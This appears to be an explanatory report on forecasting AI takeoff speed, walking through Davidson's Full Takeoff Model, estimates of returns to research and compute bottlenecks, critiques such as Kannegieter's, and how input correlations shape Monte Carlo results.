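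The value of r determines whether progress accelerates, and β determines how sharply. If β is 2 instead of 1, ten doublings take 141 months at r = 0.8 and 12 months at r = 1.2. A forecaster who knew r exactly but not β would still be unsure how long an acceleration would take.

### When AI can do only part of the research

Before AI can do all of the research, the tasks left to people limit progress. Davidson calculates the limit by combining the work done on each task:

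output = (average of (work on each task)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The bottleneck parameter ρ is negative when tasks depend on each other, and a lower value means a tighter bottleneck.

Suppose AI automates a share x of the tasks and does an unlimited amount of work on them. Those tasks then drop out of the average, because a huge number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The researchers move to the remaining tasks, so each of these gets 1/(1−x) times as much human work as before. Compared with having no AI, output rises by a factor of

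1 / (1−x)^(1 + 1/(−ρ))

With x at 50% and ρ at −0.5, the extra human work contributes a factor of 2 and the abundance of AI work a factor of 4, so the ceiling is 8. At ρ = −2, the factor from AI work is only 1.4 and the ceiling is about 2.8.

| Share of tasks automated | Ceiling at ρ = −0.5 | Ceiling at ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0x | 1.4x |
| 50% | 8x | 2.8x |
| 90% | 1,000x | 32x |
| 99% | 1,000,000x | 1,000x |

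Uncertainty about ρ matters much more near the end of takeoff than early on. The two ceilings differ by a factor of 1.4 at 20% automation and by a factor of 32 at 90%.

Research output also approaches the ceiling slowly as AI labour grows. With half the tasks automated and ρ at −0.5, AI labour equal to ten times the human workforce raises output 4.6-fold, and AI labour equal to a hundred times the human workforce raises it only 6.6-fold. Output therefore depends on how many AI researchers developers can run, as well as on the share of tasks AI can do.

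Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, turns this into two conditions for progress to keep accelerating with fixed chips and a fixed human workforce. The first is that r, measured for the efficiency of running AI researchers, exceeds 1. The second is that each doubling of cumulative research more than doubles the ceiling, by shrinking the share of tasks that only people can do. Both are necessary, because the human tasks hold research back if AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, and the same compute has to cover more tasks if AI learns new ones without becoming more efficient. In this model, people always keep some share of the tasks, but progress can still accelerate without limit if that share shrinks fast enough.

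Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52, and the return for the ceiling at 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulated draws. Efficiency is the weaker of the two in 80% of draws, and its central estimate is so close to the threshold that a small error would change the kind of outcome forecast.

The higher figure rests on more assumptions. It combines the growth in time horizons on software and research tasks with an assumed power law for how long research tasks take people. If, for example, the share of tasks longer than a given length were inversely proportional to the square root of that length, AI's time horizon would have to quadruple to halve the share left to people. A different distribution of long tasks would give a different return. The calculation also uses a ρ of about −0.64, which gives a ceiling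 of about 5.9 at 50% automation.

### What the data say about r

The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who argued in 2020 that ideas are getting harder to find. Their figures for the United States imply an r of about 0.32. At that value, research input must double about three times for productivity to double once.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, refitted the equation to the same data, with a random term to allow for irregular progress. They got an r of about 0.25, but they could not rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research input has no effect on productivity. This is because research input and productivity both rose fairly steadily from 1948 to 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. With the two series moving together so closely, the 66 years of data carry about as much information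 about λ and β separately as three independent observations would. If one assumes that λ is positive, r has a standard error of only 0.06. But β, which sets how sharply progress would speed up or slow down, is 5.4 with a standard error of 2.5.

Computer chess offers better data because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, record how much each version improves and how many tests they run. Erdil and colleagues use these records to estimate an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could be above or below 1. Research input has a statistically significant effect here, but causation might also run the other way if developers run more tests when they see promising ideas.

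The estimate of r for chess also depends heavily on the method. The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input, which for Stockfish gives 55% / 23%, or 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. This shortcut works when both series have been growing exponentially for a long time, but Stockfish's had not, since its efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a neural network. Erdil and colleagues note that Davidson used the same shortcut to estimate the returns in his takeoff model, which makes his fitted values for software and hardware less certain than one would expect from the long spending records behind them.

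For each of four other kinds of software, the only data on progress was an average rate over several years. The estimate of r started from a very wide distribution, with a 90% interval of 0.03 to 37.5, and was updated on that single observation. Research input is measured by the number of people publishing in the field.

| Field | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
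| Sample efficiency in reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which solve logic puzzles | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

Every median is above 1, but one observation cannot show whether the equation fits. The estimate for SAT solvers is especially rough because its rate of progress is inferred from a remark that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a summary of the study, therefore gives more weight to chess. It also points out that some of these estimates measure the wrong thing. The threshold at r = 1 concerns the compute needed to run AI researchers, whereas the computer vision data measure the compute needed for training, and the reinforcement learning data measure how many examples a system needs.

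Estimates for language models inherit the disagreement over algorithmic progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the growth of research input at AI companies at roughly 3x a year, based on staff numbers and the supply of chips. Dividing growth rates, with the usual warning about that shortcut, gives these values of r:

| Estimated gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
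| 1.13x a year, after Whitfill's correction | 0.1 |
| 2.7x a year, the 2024 estimate from pretraining loss | 0.9 |
| 6x a year, from capability scores | 1.6 |
| 10x a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all of training | 2.1 |

Disagreement about past progress therefore leads to disagreement about whether future progress will accelerate or fizzle out. In Tadepalli's simulation, progress keeps accelerating in none of the draws where efficiency growth is in the slowest fifth, but in 85% of those where it is in the fastest fifth.

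### Whether researchers can make up for scarce compute

Even if AI could do every task a human researcher does, it would still need compute to run experiments. With a fixed stock of chips, more AI researchers would have to share the same compute for experiments.

The bottleneck equation applies here too, with labour and compute in place of the automated and human tasks. If the two have equal weight and start at the same level, unlimited labour raises research output at most fourfold at ρ = −0.5 and 1.4-fold at ρ = −2. When ρ is negative, software progress would slow down unless β were also negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find, but then human researchers alone could produce an explosion. If ρ is above zero, labour can replace compute, and an explosion again requires r to exceed 1. If ρ is zero, r has to exceed 1 divided by labour's weight, which is 2 if labour and compute have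 equal weight.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines which case applies, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages during that time. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, compute and researchers are probably good substitutes.

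They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, 1 / (1−ρ), which is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. An elasticity above 1 corresponds to a positive ρ and one below 1 to a negative ρ. Their first version of the model counts all research compute equally and gives an elasticity of 2.58, so labour can easily replace compute. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. This version gives −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

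The uncertainty lies in the choice between the two versions. Their standard errors are 0.34 and 0.18, small enough that a forecaster who trusted either version would think the question almost settled. Theory doesn't settle the choice, because researchers can learn a lot from small experiments, but nobody knows how much they can learn without large ones.

The data are also weaker than those standard errors imply. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of possible large experiments never changed, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. In one robustness check, a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1, although they describe the results as qualitatively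 similar.

### Whether the loop sustains itself yet

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, avoids having to model every task or experiment. It asks how much one generation of AI contributes to the next. With capability measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, progress in software sustains its own acceleration if

r × (growth in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of software growth) > 1

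The calculation sets r to 1 because software and research input both triple each year. The third factor is about 6.5, because a model gains about 6.5 points when its effective training compute rises by a factor of e, or about 2.7. One index point therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research at least 15% more productive.

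No one has measured that figure directly. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using AI in 2026, compared with no clear gain in early 2025. The index rose by 16 points over that period, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. On that estimate, the product of the three factors is about 0.56, well below 1.

Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. If the true gain were twofold, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, each index point would add about 4% and the product would fall to 0.28. The product depends just as much on r. If software efficiency improved 10x a year while research input still tripled, r would be 2.1 and the fourfold gain would bring the product to about 1.2. The estimate of 0.56 is therefore weak evidence that the loop does not yet sustain itself. It is also an average over a period in which AI became much more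 useful for research, so recent index points may have added more than earlier ones.

Crossing the threshold would not guarantee a long acceleration. Suppose training has two steps that use equal compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that step's compute to zero, training would be only twice as efficient. METR found a similar limit when AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

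An acceleration could also be confined to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimising code. Algorithms would then improve rapidly without AI getting much better at other work in the economy, and takeoff in Davidson's sense would take longer than the growth of software efficiency suggests.

### The case for explosive economic growth

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips. If better AI raises output and some of the extra output buys more chips, research input grows faster than software alone would allow. When compute grows as fast as software efficiency, research input rises with the square of S, and progress accelerates if r is above 0.5. The estimate of r for chess is above this threshold, but the one for the US economy is not. Epoch AI considers accelerating growth likely if AI automates research while the supply of compute expands, but it finds no strong evidence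 that software alone could cause it.

Economic history gives this idea some support. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses data from the economist David Roodman to calculate how long world output took to double. The doubling time was 539 years in 1500, 83 years in 1870 and 33 years in 1913. Models often explain this acceleration by a loop in which more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. AI could restart the loop, because greater output can increase the number of AI researchers far faster than the number of human ones.

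Since 1913, however, the pattern has been much weaker. The doubling time fell to 15 years in 1977, then rose to 23 in 2000 and was 19 in 2019. If each doubling after that 19-year one took half as long as the one before, output would become infinite within another 19 years. If doubling times instead shrank by a factor of 1.2, the most recent ratio, it would take 95 years, and if they stayed constant, output would never become infinite.

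Roodman's stochastic model replaces such fixed ratios with probabilities. In the form that Erdil and colleagues set out, with Y for output, it reads

dY/Y = θ × Y^(−β) dt + s × Y^(−β/2) dW

The first term is the predictable part of growth. The second adds random shocks, with dW as the shock at each moment and s as its typical size. If β is negative, growth speeds up as output rises. Substituting X = Y^β gives an equation for X with a constant trend and random shocks proportional to the square root of X. That equation has an exact solution for the probability of every future level of output. With a negative β, output becomes infinite when X reaches zero, so the chance of an explosion by a given year is the chance that X has reached zero by then.

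In the model, good and bad periods are independent shocks around one permanent law, so the slower acceleration since 1913 could be bad luck. If the law itself changed, for example because richer people stopped having more children, the probabilities for the coming decades come from the wrong equation. The model also has no separate term for AI, so it can at most show that accelerating growth has a precedent.

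### The case against

Physical limits are the main reason to doubt an economic explosion. In Davidson's model, an unlimited supply of cognitive labour raises world output only about fourfold if physical capital and technology stay fixed. More planning, for example, can't replace the materials and machines needed to build a house. Further growth depends on how fast people or AI systems build more capital and improve technology.

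Paying for more compute may also become a problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that productivity will grow too slowly to fund the rising cost of AI research. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, and on average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. The paper also reports that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

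These figures describe the whole economy, but the loop can be much stronger inside an AI company, where revenue and investment already pay for more chips. Such a company could speed up its research for years before national statistics showed a change. It would still have to wait for factories and power plants, so this loop is slower than one that runs through software alone.

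## The Full Takeoff Model and its Monte Carlo simulation

Davidson's Full Takeoff Model combines a training requirement, growth equations for research and a path for investment in one simulation, and calculates when AI could automate each share of the economy's tasks. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces a website where readers can rerun the simulation with their own inputs. Epoch AI also wrote the code and ran the simulations.

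### One time step

According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the core of the model is three production functions, which are equations that turn inputs such as labour into output. They cover goods and services, hardware research and software research, and all three use the bottleneck equation with ρ. Each time step runs through the same calculation:

1. Multiply software efficiency, FLOP per dollar and dollars spent to get the effective compute of the largest training run.
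2. Convert that into the share of tasks AI can perform. In Davidson's best-guess run, 1e32 FLOP is enough for 20% of tasks and 1e36 for all of them.
3. Check whether the world has enough compute to run AI on those tasks, which gives the share AI can automate.
4. Divide workers, equipment and compute among the three sectors, with people moving to the tasks AI can't do.
5. Calculate world output and the amount of hardware and software research.
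6. Use the new research to raise software efficiency and FLOP per dollar, and the larger economy to raise spending on the next training run.

The third step rarely changes the result. Davidson calculates that by the time a developer could train AGI, under his best-guess training requirement, the world could run about 10 trillion copies of it. Developers might use this spare compute earlier by letting a weaker model think for longer, which he thinks could reduce the training run needed for full automation by 1 to 3 OOMs. Adding this option to the best-guess run brings full automation forward by about five years.

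In the sixth step, each doubling of cumulative software research spending yields about 1.25 doublings of software efficiency. If cumulative spending grows by 25% a year, efficiency grows by 31% and doubles every 2.2 years. Suppose AI then does enough of the work to double the research added each year. Efficiency would double every 1.1 years at first, but progress would slow as ideas became harder to find, unless AI took over more tasks.

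Doubling what the field adds each year takes more than twice as much research input, because some of the work is duplicated. The parameter λ in the growth equation, called the parallelisation penalty, measures this duplication. At the best-guess value of 0.7, doubling the yearly addition takes about 2.7 times as much input. Automation and human investment multiply each other, so if people double the input to hardware research and AI doubles it again, the input rises fourfold.

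Some research tasks need equipment that neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs with no extra equipment would speed up hardware research about 100-fold. In software research, the equipment is compute for experiments. The model also caps software efficiency and FLOP per dollar, and allows for a delay between designing a better chip and producing it.

In the model, faster economic growth increases AI budgets. Without AI, world output grows by about 3% a year. If automation raises that to 7%, spending on the largest training run also grows 4 percentage points faster.

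### The wake-up

At first, investment in the model grows at about its recent pace. Inputs to hardware research, meaning people and equipment, grow by about 4% a year, and the software research workforce by about 20%. The "wake-up" comes when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks, worth roughly $3 trillion a year. From then on, hardware research inputs grow by 17% a year and the software workforce by 25%. The main text of the report puts the threshold at 6%, but a footnote in Open Philanthropy's edition gives 3%.

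The wake-up has a bigger effect on training budgets. World spending on AI compute doubles about every three years, and the share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run climbs quickly until it reaches a cap. Davidson says this share roughly triples each year, but the growth rate he lists beside that description, 72% with continuous compounding, would only double it. At that rate, the share takes a little over three years to rise tenfold, instead of about two.

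Chips respond more slowly because a jump in annual hardware research spending changes the cumulative total only gradually. Each doubling of that total yields roughly five doublings of FLOP per dollar. When annual spending growth jumps from 5% to 17%, the cumulative total takes about eight years to reach a growth rate of 10%. Over those eight years, the doubling time of FLOP per dollar falls from roughly three years to 1.4 years.

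Davidson chose these growth rates by looking at cases where demand suddenly rose. For hardware research he used past growth in the field and in American defence and space research after the Second World War. For chip production he used recent semiconductor revenue, the time it takes to build a factory and wartime munitions output. He calls his assumptions about investment "hacky" because the model doesn't represent why anyone decides to invest.

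Takeoff starts at 20% automation, when the investment boom is already under way. An earlier wake-up would bring AGI sooner, but it would also leave less room for the largest training run's share of the world's chips to grow during takeoff, because more of that growth would already have happened.

### Evidence for the effective FLOP gap

Davidson's best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs, and he considers anything from about 1 to 8 plausible.

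The training requirement sets an upper limit on the gap. The largest training run he considers used about 3e24 FLOP, and AI could not yet perform 20% of tasks. If AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, the gap can be at most 11.5 OOMs. He then tightens the limit to 9 because he thinks a training run 300 times larger still wouldn't be enough for 20% of tasks. His summary gives the first limit as 7.5, apparently a slip, since 7.5 is already below 9.

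Comparisons between AI models suggest a gap of about 5 OOMs. Davidson guesses that going from 20% of tasks to all of them would take two improvements as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3, which was 2.5 OOMs. Language models also look likely to solve some benchmarks with about 4 OOMs less compute than others. He expects a wider gap across the economy, where tasks vary more than in benchmarks.

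Comparisons between brains suggest a smaller gap. Among people, a brain 10% larger is associated with about 5 extra IQ points. If that trend held over a much larger range, a brain ten times larger would add about 120 points, which Davidson thinks would be enough to go from performing 20% of tasks to 100%. A model ten times larger needs about 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be 2 OOMs. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he makes a similar argument from chimpanzees. Human brains have about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, and a model three times larger needs about ten times the training compute. If chimpanzees couldn't do 20% of our cognitive tasks even after evolving to do them, the gap might be only 1 OOM.

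These comparisons treat intelligence as a single scale, as Davidson acknowledges. AI already has enormous advantages in memory, speed and reliability, which might let it automate 20% of tasks long before it could do the rest. Most people farmed in 1700, and we may have since automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks they did, using machines that were nowhere near able to do all of them. This is a good reason to trust the brain evidence less than the comparisons between models.

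Horizon length could widen the gap further. If 20% of tasks need training data points of only about ten seconds but the rest need data points of about a month, the difference in horizon alone adds more than 5 OOMs.

Partly automating a job is hard, which suggests a narrower gap. The tasks in a job depend on each other in messy ways, and firms typically take decades to reorganise work so that machines can do part of it. Davidson's definition of "readily" allows only a year for this, so an AI that can readily do a fifth of a job may need to be almost good enough to do all of it.

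Davidson settles on a gap of 4 OOMs as a compromise. A gap below about 2 OOMs would fit badly with how AI models have improved, and one much above 5 would fit badly with the data on brains. None of this evidence measures the gap directly, and the resulting estimates differ by several OOMs.

### How the simulation draws its inputs

For every input except the training requirement, Davidson specified a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value, where "aggressive" means favouring a fast takeoff. In each of the 10,000 runs, the simulation is equally likely to draw an input from the range between the conservative value and the best guess or from the range between the best guess and the aggressive value. The draw is log-uniform, so if the range were 1 to 100, a value between 1 and 10 would be as likely as one between 10 and 100.

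If the limits for the gap are 1 and 8 OOMs and the best guess is 4, half of the draws are spread evenly between 1 and 4 and the other half evenly between 4 and 8. A gap between 1 and 2 OOMs then has a probability of about 17%, and one between 7 and 8 has a probability of 12.5%. This method makes the best guess the median of the draws, even when the limits are not equally far from it. Davidson also correlated some of the inputs, such as investment in hardware and in software.

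Davidson took the training requirement from Cotra's distribution but assumed that AGI takes an order of magnitude more compute than transformative AI. He also lowered, from 10% to 4%, the probability that even as much compute as evolution used would not be enough.

The simulation rejects any combination of inputs implying that AI could already readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, because that contradicts what is known about AI. It then redraws every input except the training requirement until the combination passes. Davidson excluded the training requirement because Cotra had already reduced the probability of low requirements for the same reason, and a second reduction would count the evidence twice.

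This filter lowers the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3. In a simplified version, the only rule is that AI needs more than 3e24 FLOP to perform 20% of tasks. If the training requirement is 1e28 FLOP, the gap must be smaller than about 3.5 OOMs, and the draws that pass have a median of about 2.3. If the requirement is 1e36 FLOP, every gap up to 8 OOMs passes and the median stays at 4. The filter therefore lowers the median gap only in runs where AGI takes relatively little compute to train. The real rule is stricter because it also rejects draws in which AI can do far less than 20% of tasks.

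When a low compute requirement conflicts with a wide gap, the simulation always keeps the requirement and redraws the gap. In his strongest case for a slow takeoff, Davidson instead suggests treating a wide gap as evidence that AGI needs more compute. Forecasters who trust the evidence for a wide gap more than they trust the biological anchors should prefer his approach. That would be a reasonable choice given how widely the anchors disagree, and it would make AGI arrive later and takeoff slower.

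### Results

Davidson reports two simulations, one with his median training requirement of about 1e36 FLOP and one with a median of about 1e31 FLOP. In the table, the date is the first year in which AI could readily automate all cognitive tasks, and takeoff is measured in years.

| Percentile | Date, 1e36 | Takeoff, 1e36 | Date, 1e31 | Takeoff, 1e31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025.7 | 0.3 | 2024.8 | 0.2 |
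| 10% | 2029.6 | 0.8 | 2027.0 | 0.5 |
| 20% | 2032.7 | 1.2 | 2028.6 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 2043.3 | 2.9 | 2033.7 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 2070.3 | 7.6 | 2044.1 | 3.9 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 2054.9 | 6.1 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 28 | 2100 or later | 20 |

Each column has its own ranking of the runs, so the run with the median date need not have the median takeoff.

The takeoff figures cover only runs that reach full automation before 2100, which excludes between 10% and 20% of runs in the main simulation. If all the excluded runs would have had slow takeoffs, including them would raise the median from 2.9 years to between 3.4 and 4.2, judging by interpolation between the published percentiles. The real effect may be smaller. Davidson thinks that avoiding AGI until after 2060 probably takes both a high training requirement and a narrow gap, because with a wide gap weaker AI would have arrived early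 enough to speed up research. AI crosses a narrow gap quickly once it reaches it, so some of the excluded runs may have had fast takeoffs.

A lower training requirement shortens takeoff by limiting the size of the gap and by letting AI reach it while developers can still put a much larger share of the world's chips into one training run. Davidson estimates that this share had room to grow by 3 to 4 OOMs when he wrote, but would have room for only 1 to 2 by 2030. Most of the takeoffs shorter than a year combine a small gap with plenty of room for this share to grow. He found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years without a training requirement of at least 1e38 FLOP.

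The median takeoff also depends on which tasks are counted, and is 4.3 years when measured from 20% to 100% of the tasks in hardware and software research instead of the whole economy. In many runs, research is easier to automate than other work, so AI has already taken over much of it by the time it can do 20% of the economy's tasks. Davidson expects research to be roughly 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by then.

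Most of the acceleration comes right at the end. The table gives median doubling times in years.

| Years before full automation | FLOP per dollar | Software efficiency | World output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 21.1 |
| 5 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 8.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Together, cheaper compute and better software add about 0.2 OOMs a year ten years before full automation and about 2.5 OOMs a year in the final year. These sums are approximate because the medians for each column come from different runs. Davidson warns that output grows too fast in the model because it assumes firms deploy AI without delay.

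The median date of 2043 is ten years earlier than Cotra's 2053, although both forecasts start from nearly the same distribution for the training requirement. Davidson attributes about six years of the difference to early AI systems speeding up research and the economy, and about two to faster growth in training budgets. A wider gap increases the effect of early AI systems, because they then have more time to speed up research and the economy.

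### Why eight years becomes three

Davidson's three headline estimates of takeoff speed are 8 years from the toy calculation, 5 from the full model with best-guess inputs, and 3 from the simulation. Two intermediate results explain most of the differences between them.

| Calculation | Takeoff (years) |
|---|---|
| Toy calculation, 4 OOMs at 0.5 OOMs a year | 8 |
| Full model with best guesses, without automation | 12 |
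| Full model with best guesses and automation | 5 |
| Median after sampling and filtering the inputs | 4 |
| Median after also letting research be easier to automate than other work | 3 |

The full model starts with a slower takeoff than the toy calculation because it includes more bottlenecks. Automation then makes takeoff about 2.5 times faster, bringing it to 5 years. Narrowing the gap from 4 to 3.3 would by itself shorten this to 4.1 years (5 × 3.3 / 4), which almost exactly matches the next reduction. That reduction of about a year therefore comes from the filter, and would be smaller if the simulation redrew the training requirement instead of the gap. The last year of reduction comes from uncertainty about how much easier research is to automate than the rest of the economy. This input can differ from its best guess mainly in one direction, because research may be much easier to automate,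 and the best-guess run leaves out most of that possibility.

### Davidson's adjustments

Davidson didn't adopt the simulation's output as his own forecast. The table compares the two, in years of takeoff.

| Percentile | Simulation | Davidson's own view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 |

He assigns an extra 10% to a takeoff of under a year, mostly because capability could jump. He gives about a 6% chance to a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. He also lengthens takeoff by 30% to account for the time needed to deploy AI in research, move people to new work and gather data. He didn't allow for governments or companies deliberately slowing down because of catastrophic risks.

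The two adjustments nearly cancel at the median. Applying both to the simulation's percentiles gives a median of about 3 years and a 90th percentile of about 15. Davidson's 90th percentile is 20 years, so he put more probability on slow takeoffs than the two listed adjustments explain.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives about a 25% chance of a takeoff under a year if AGI arrives by 2100. It describes its probabilities as "massively in flux", and they depend heavily on the training requirement. With a median requirement of 1e31 FLOP, the 25% would rise to about 40%.

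### Kannegieter's case for longer timelines

Trent Kannegieter, in *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* (2023), accepts the model's central feedback loop but gives five reasons to expect AGI later. The first is data, which the model omits. AI-generated text may degrade the web as a source of training data, and lawsuits or publishers may block access to the best material. Davidson broadly agrees, but replies that AI-generated data might be better than random internet text.

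The second reason is that the algorithms of 2020 may be unable to reason abstractly, however much compute they are given. If so, developers would have to wait for new ideas. As evidence, Kannegieter cited ARC, a set of visual puzzles on which the best program had scored 31% by November 2023 and people averaged 84%. That example is out of date, since OpenAI's o3 model passed the human average in December 2024 with a score of 87.5%. The result doesn't prove that compute alone would have been enough, because developers also changed their training methods.

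Third, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan could destroy the factories that make most of the world's leading chips, which Kannegieter thinks would cause a delay of about 20 months. He cites a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus of a 40% chance of a full-scale invasion by 2035. Multiplying the two gives an average delay of 8 months, which is small compared with the spread of the simulation's dates.

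The fourth argument is that automation may raise output by less than the model calculates, leaving less money for AI. Davidson assumes that AI does at least as much work on each automated task as people did, but a firm may profit from replacing people with something worse. Suppose a trader earns a bank $150,000 a year for a salary of $100,000. A program that earns $140,000 and needs no salary is more profitable, even though the bank's revenue falls. Displaced workers may also end up in less productive jobs. Kannegieter adds that such "good enough" AI might reach 20% of tasks early and take much longer to reach 100%, which would lengthen takeoff. In reply, Davidson called his assumptions about output aggressive and unrealistic, but doubted that they mattered much, because the fraction of output that people invest in AI matters more than total output.

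The last reason is the only one that Kannegieter tests in the model. He argues that the parallelisation penalty should be far harsher, because rival companies and countries duplicate each other's work and a boom attracts investors who can't judge the technology. One study he cites puts λ between 0.02 and 0.13. Doubling the research input speeds up progress by 62% if λ is 0.7, but by only 7% if it is 0.1. Lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation from 2040 to 2045 with the best-guess inputs. A commenter found a delay of two years with the aggressive inputs and three with his own, and Kannegieter agreed that the five-year delay applies only to the best-guess run.

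The same commenter pointed out that many other fields have secretive competitors and ill-informed investors. He also questioned whether the penalty should apply when AI makes each researcher twice as fast, since that adds no researchers to the field. Kannegieter conceded that duplication isn't unique to AI, but still argued that hype makes the problem worse.

Davidson replied that part of the usual penalty comes from hiring less able people as a field grows, which doesn't happen with copies of the same AI. He added that a harsh penalty makes it more valuable to run AI researchers faster. If λ is 0.1, running ten times as many AI researchers speeds up progress by only 26%, but using the same compute to run the original number ten times as fast could speed it up as much as tenfold. A harsher penalty could therefore delay AGI and still make progress faster once AGI arrives.

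## Dependence between the inputs

Two forecasters can agree on the distribution of every input and still disagree about how long or short takeoff could be, because they have different views on which values tend to occur together. Correlation measures this tendency on a scale from −1 to +1. It is positive if high values of one input tend to occur with high values of the other, and negative if they tend to occur with low values.

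In the simple model T = G / v, log T = log G − log v. Suppose both logarithms follow bell curves, with standard deviations σ_G and σ_v and a correlation of c. The variance of log T, which is the square of its standard deviation, is then

σ_T² = σ_G² + σ_v² − 2c × σ_G × σ_v

Suppose the base-10 logarithm of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.3 and the logarithm of the speed has a standard deviation of 0.2. Takeoff length is the gap divided by the speed, so the variance of its logarithm is 0.13 − 0.12c, where c is the correlation between the two logarithms. If they are independent, c is 0 and the standard deviation is 0.36. A 90% range extends 1.645 standard deviations, or 0.59, on either side of the median, so within that range takeoff could be longer or shorter than its median by a factor of up to 10^0.59, or about 3.9. The table applies this to a median takeoff of three years.

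| Correlation of gap and speed | Factor either way | 90% range (years) | Chance of takeoff under a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 2.0 | 1.5–6.0 | 0.5% |
| 0 | 3.9 | 0.8–12 | 9% |
| −0.8 | 6.1 | 0.5–18 | 16% |

A positive correlation narrows the range because wide gaps then tend to come with fast growth. The median is three years in every row, so correlation matters little for a central estimate but a great deal for estimating the risk of a takeoff that lasts only a few months. *Improvements on the Development of Correlated Input Variables for Monte Carlo Simulation* (Henke, 2021) describes the same problem in cost estimates, where inaccurate correlations inflate or shrink the variance of the total.

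### The correlations Davidson chose

Davidson considers three correlations the most important in his simulation:

- Growth in AI investment has a strong correlation across areas. If spending on software research grows quickly, he expects spending on hardware research to do the same.
- The training requirement has a medium correlation with the effective FLOP gap. If AGI needs an expensive method such as long-horizon training, AI is more likely to manage 20% of tasks with far less compute than AGI.
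- The training requirement has a medium correlation with investment growth. A lower requirement goes with faster growth, because investment starts from a lower base.

All three tend to widen the range of takeoff times. In the earlier example, the contributions of spending, cheaper compute and better algorithms to the speed each have a standard deviation of 0.1 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year. Their sum has a standard deviation of 0.17 OOMs a year if they are independent and 0.28 if each pair has a correlation of 0.8.

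A high training requirement tends to bring both a wide gap and slow investment growth, so the two tend to occur together even if neither affects the other. If the requirement has a correlation of 0.5 with the gap and −0.5 with the speed of investment growth, and nothing else connects the gap and the speed, then the gap and the speed have a correlation of −0.25. This raises the factor in the table from 3.9 to about 4.5.

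Davidson thinks he probably set the correlations too high, which makes extreme outcomes too common. He adds that his sampling makes them less common, since no input can fall outside its conservative and aggressive values. But according to the instructions for Epoch's *Full Takeoff Model*, the simulation's code, those values are the 5th and 95th percentiles, which would put a tenth of the draws outside the range. If the published results came from that version, the sampling did less to offset the high correlations.

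Some dependence belongs in the equations rather than in the correlations between inputs. When AI speeds up research, a wider gap gives it more time to do so, which raises the average speed of the crossing. The simulation already calculates this effect, so a forecaster who also entered a positive correlation between gap and speed for the same reason would count it twice.

### A dependence built into the automation curve

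Besides the correlations Davidson listed, the model has another dependence in its automation curve, which sets how much compute AI needs to perform each share of tasks. Only two of these requirements are inputs, those for 20% and 100% of tasks (AGI), and a fixed rule sets the rest. The code divides the gap between the two into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale. AI can perform 50% of tasks at four steps below the AGI requirement, 20% at seven, 10% at 8.5, 5% at 9.5 and none at 10.5. The code draws straight lines between these points.

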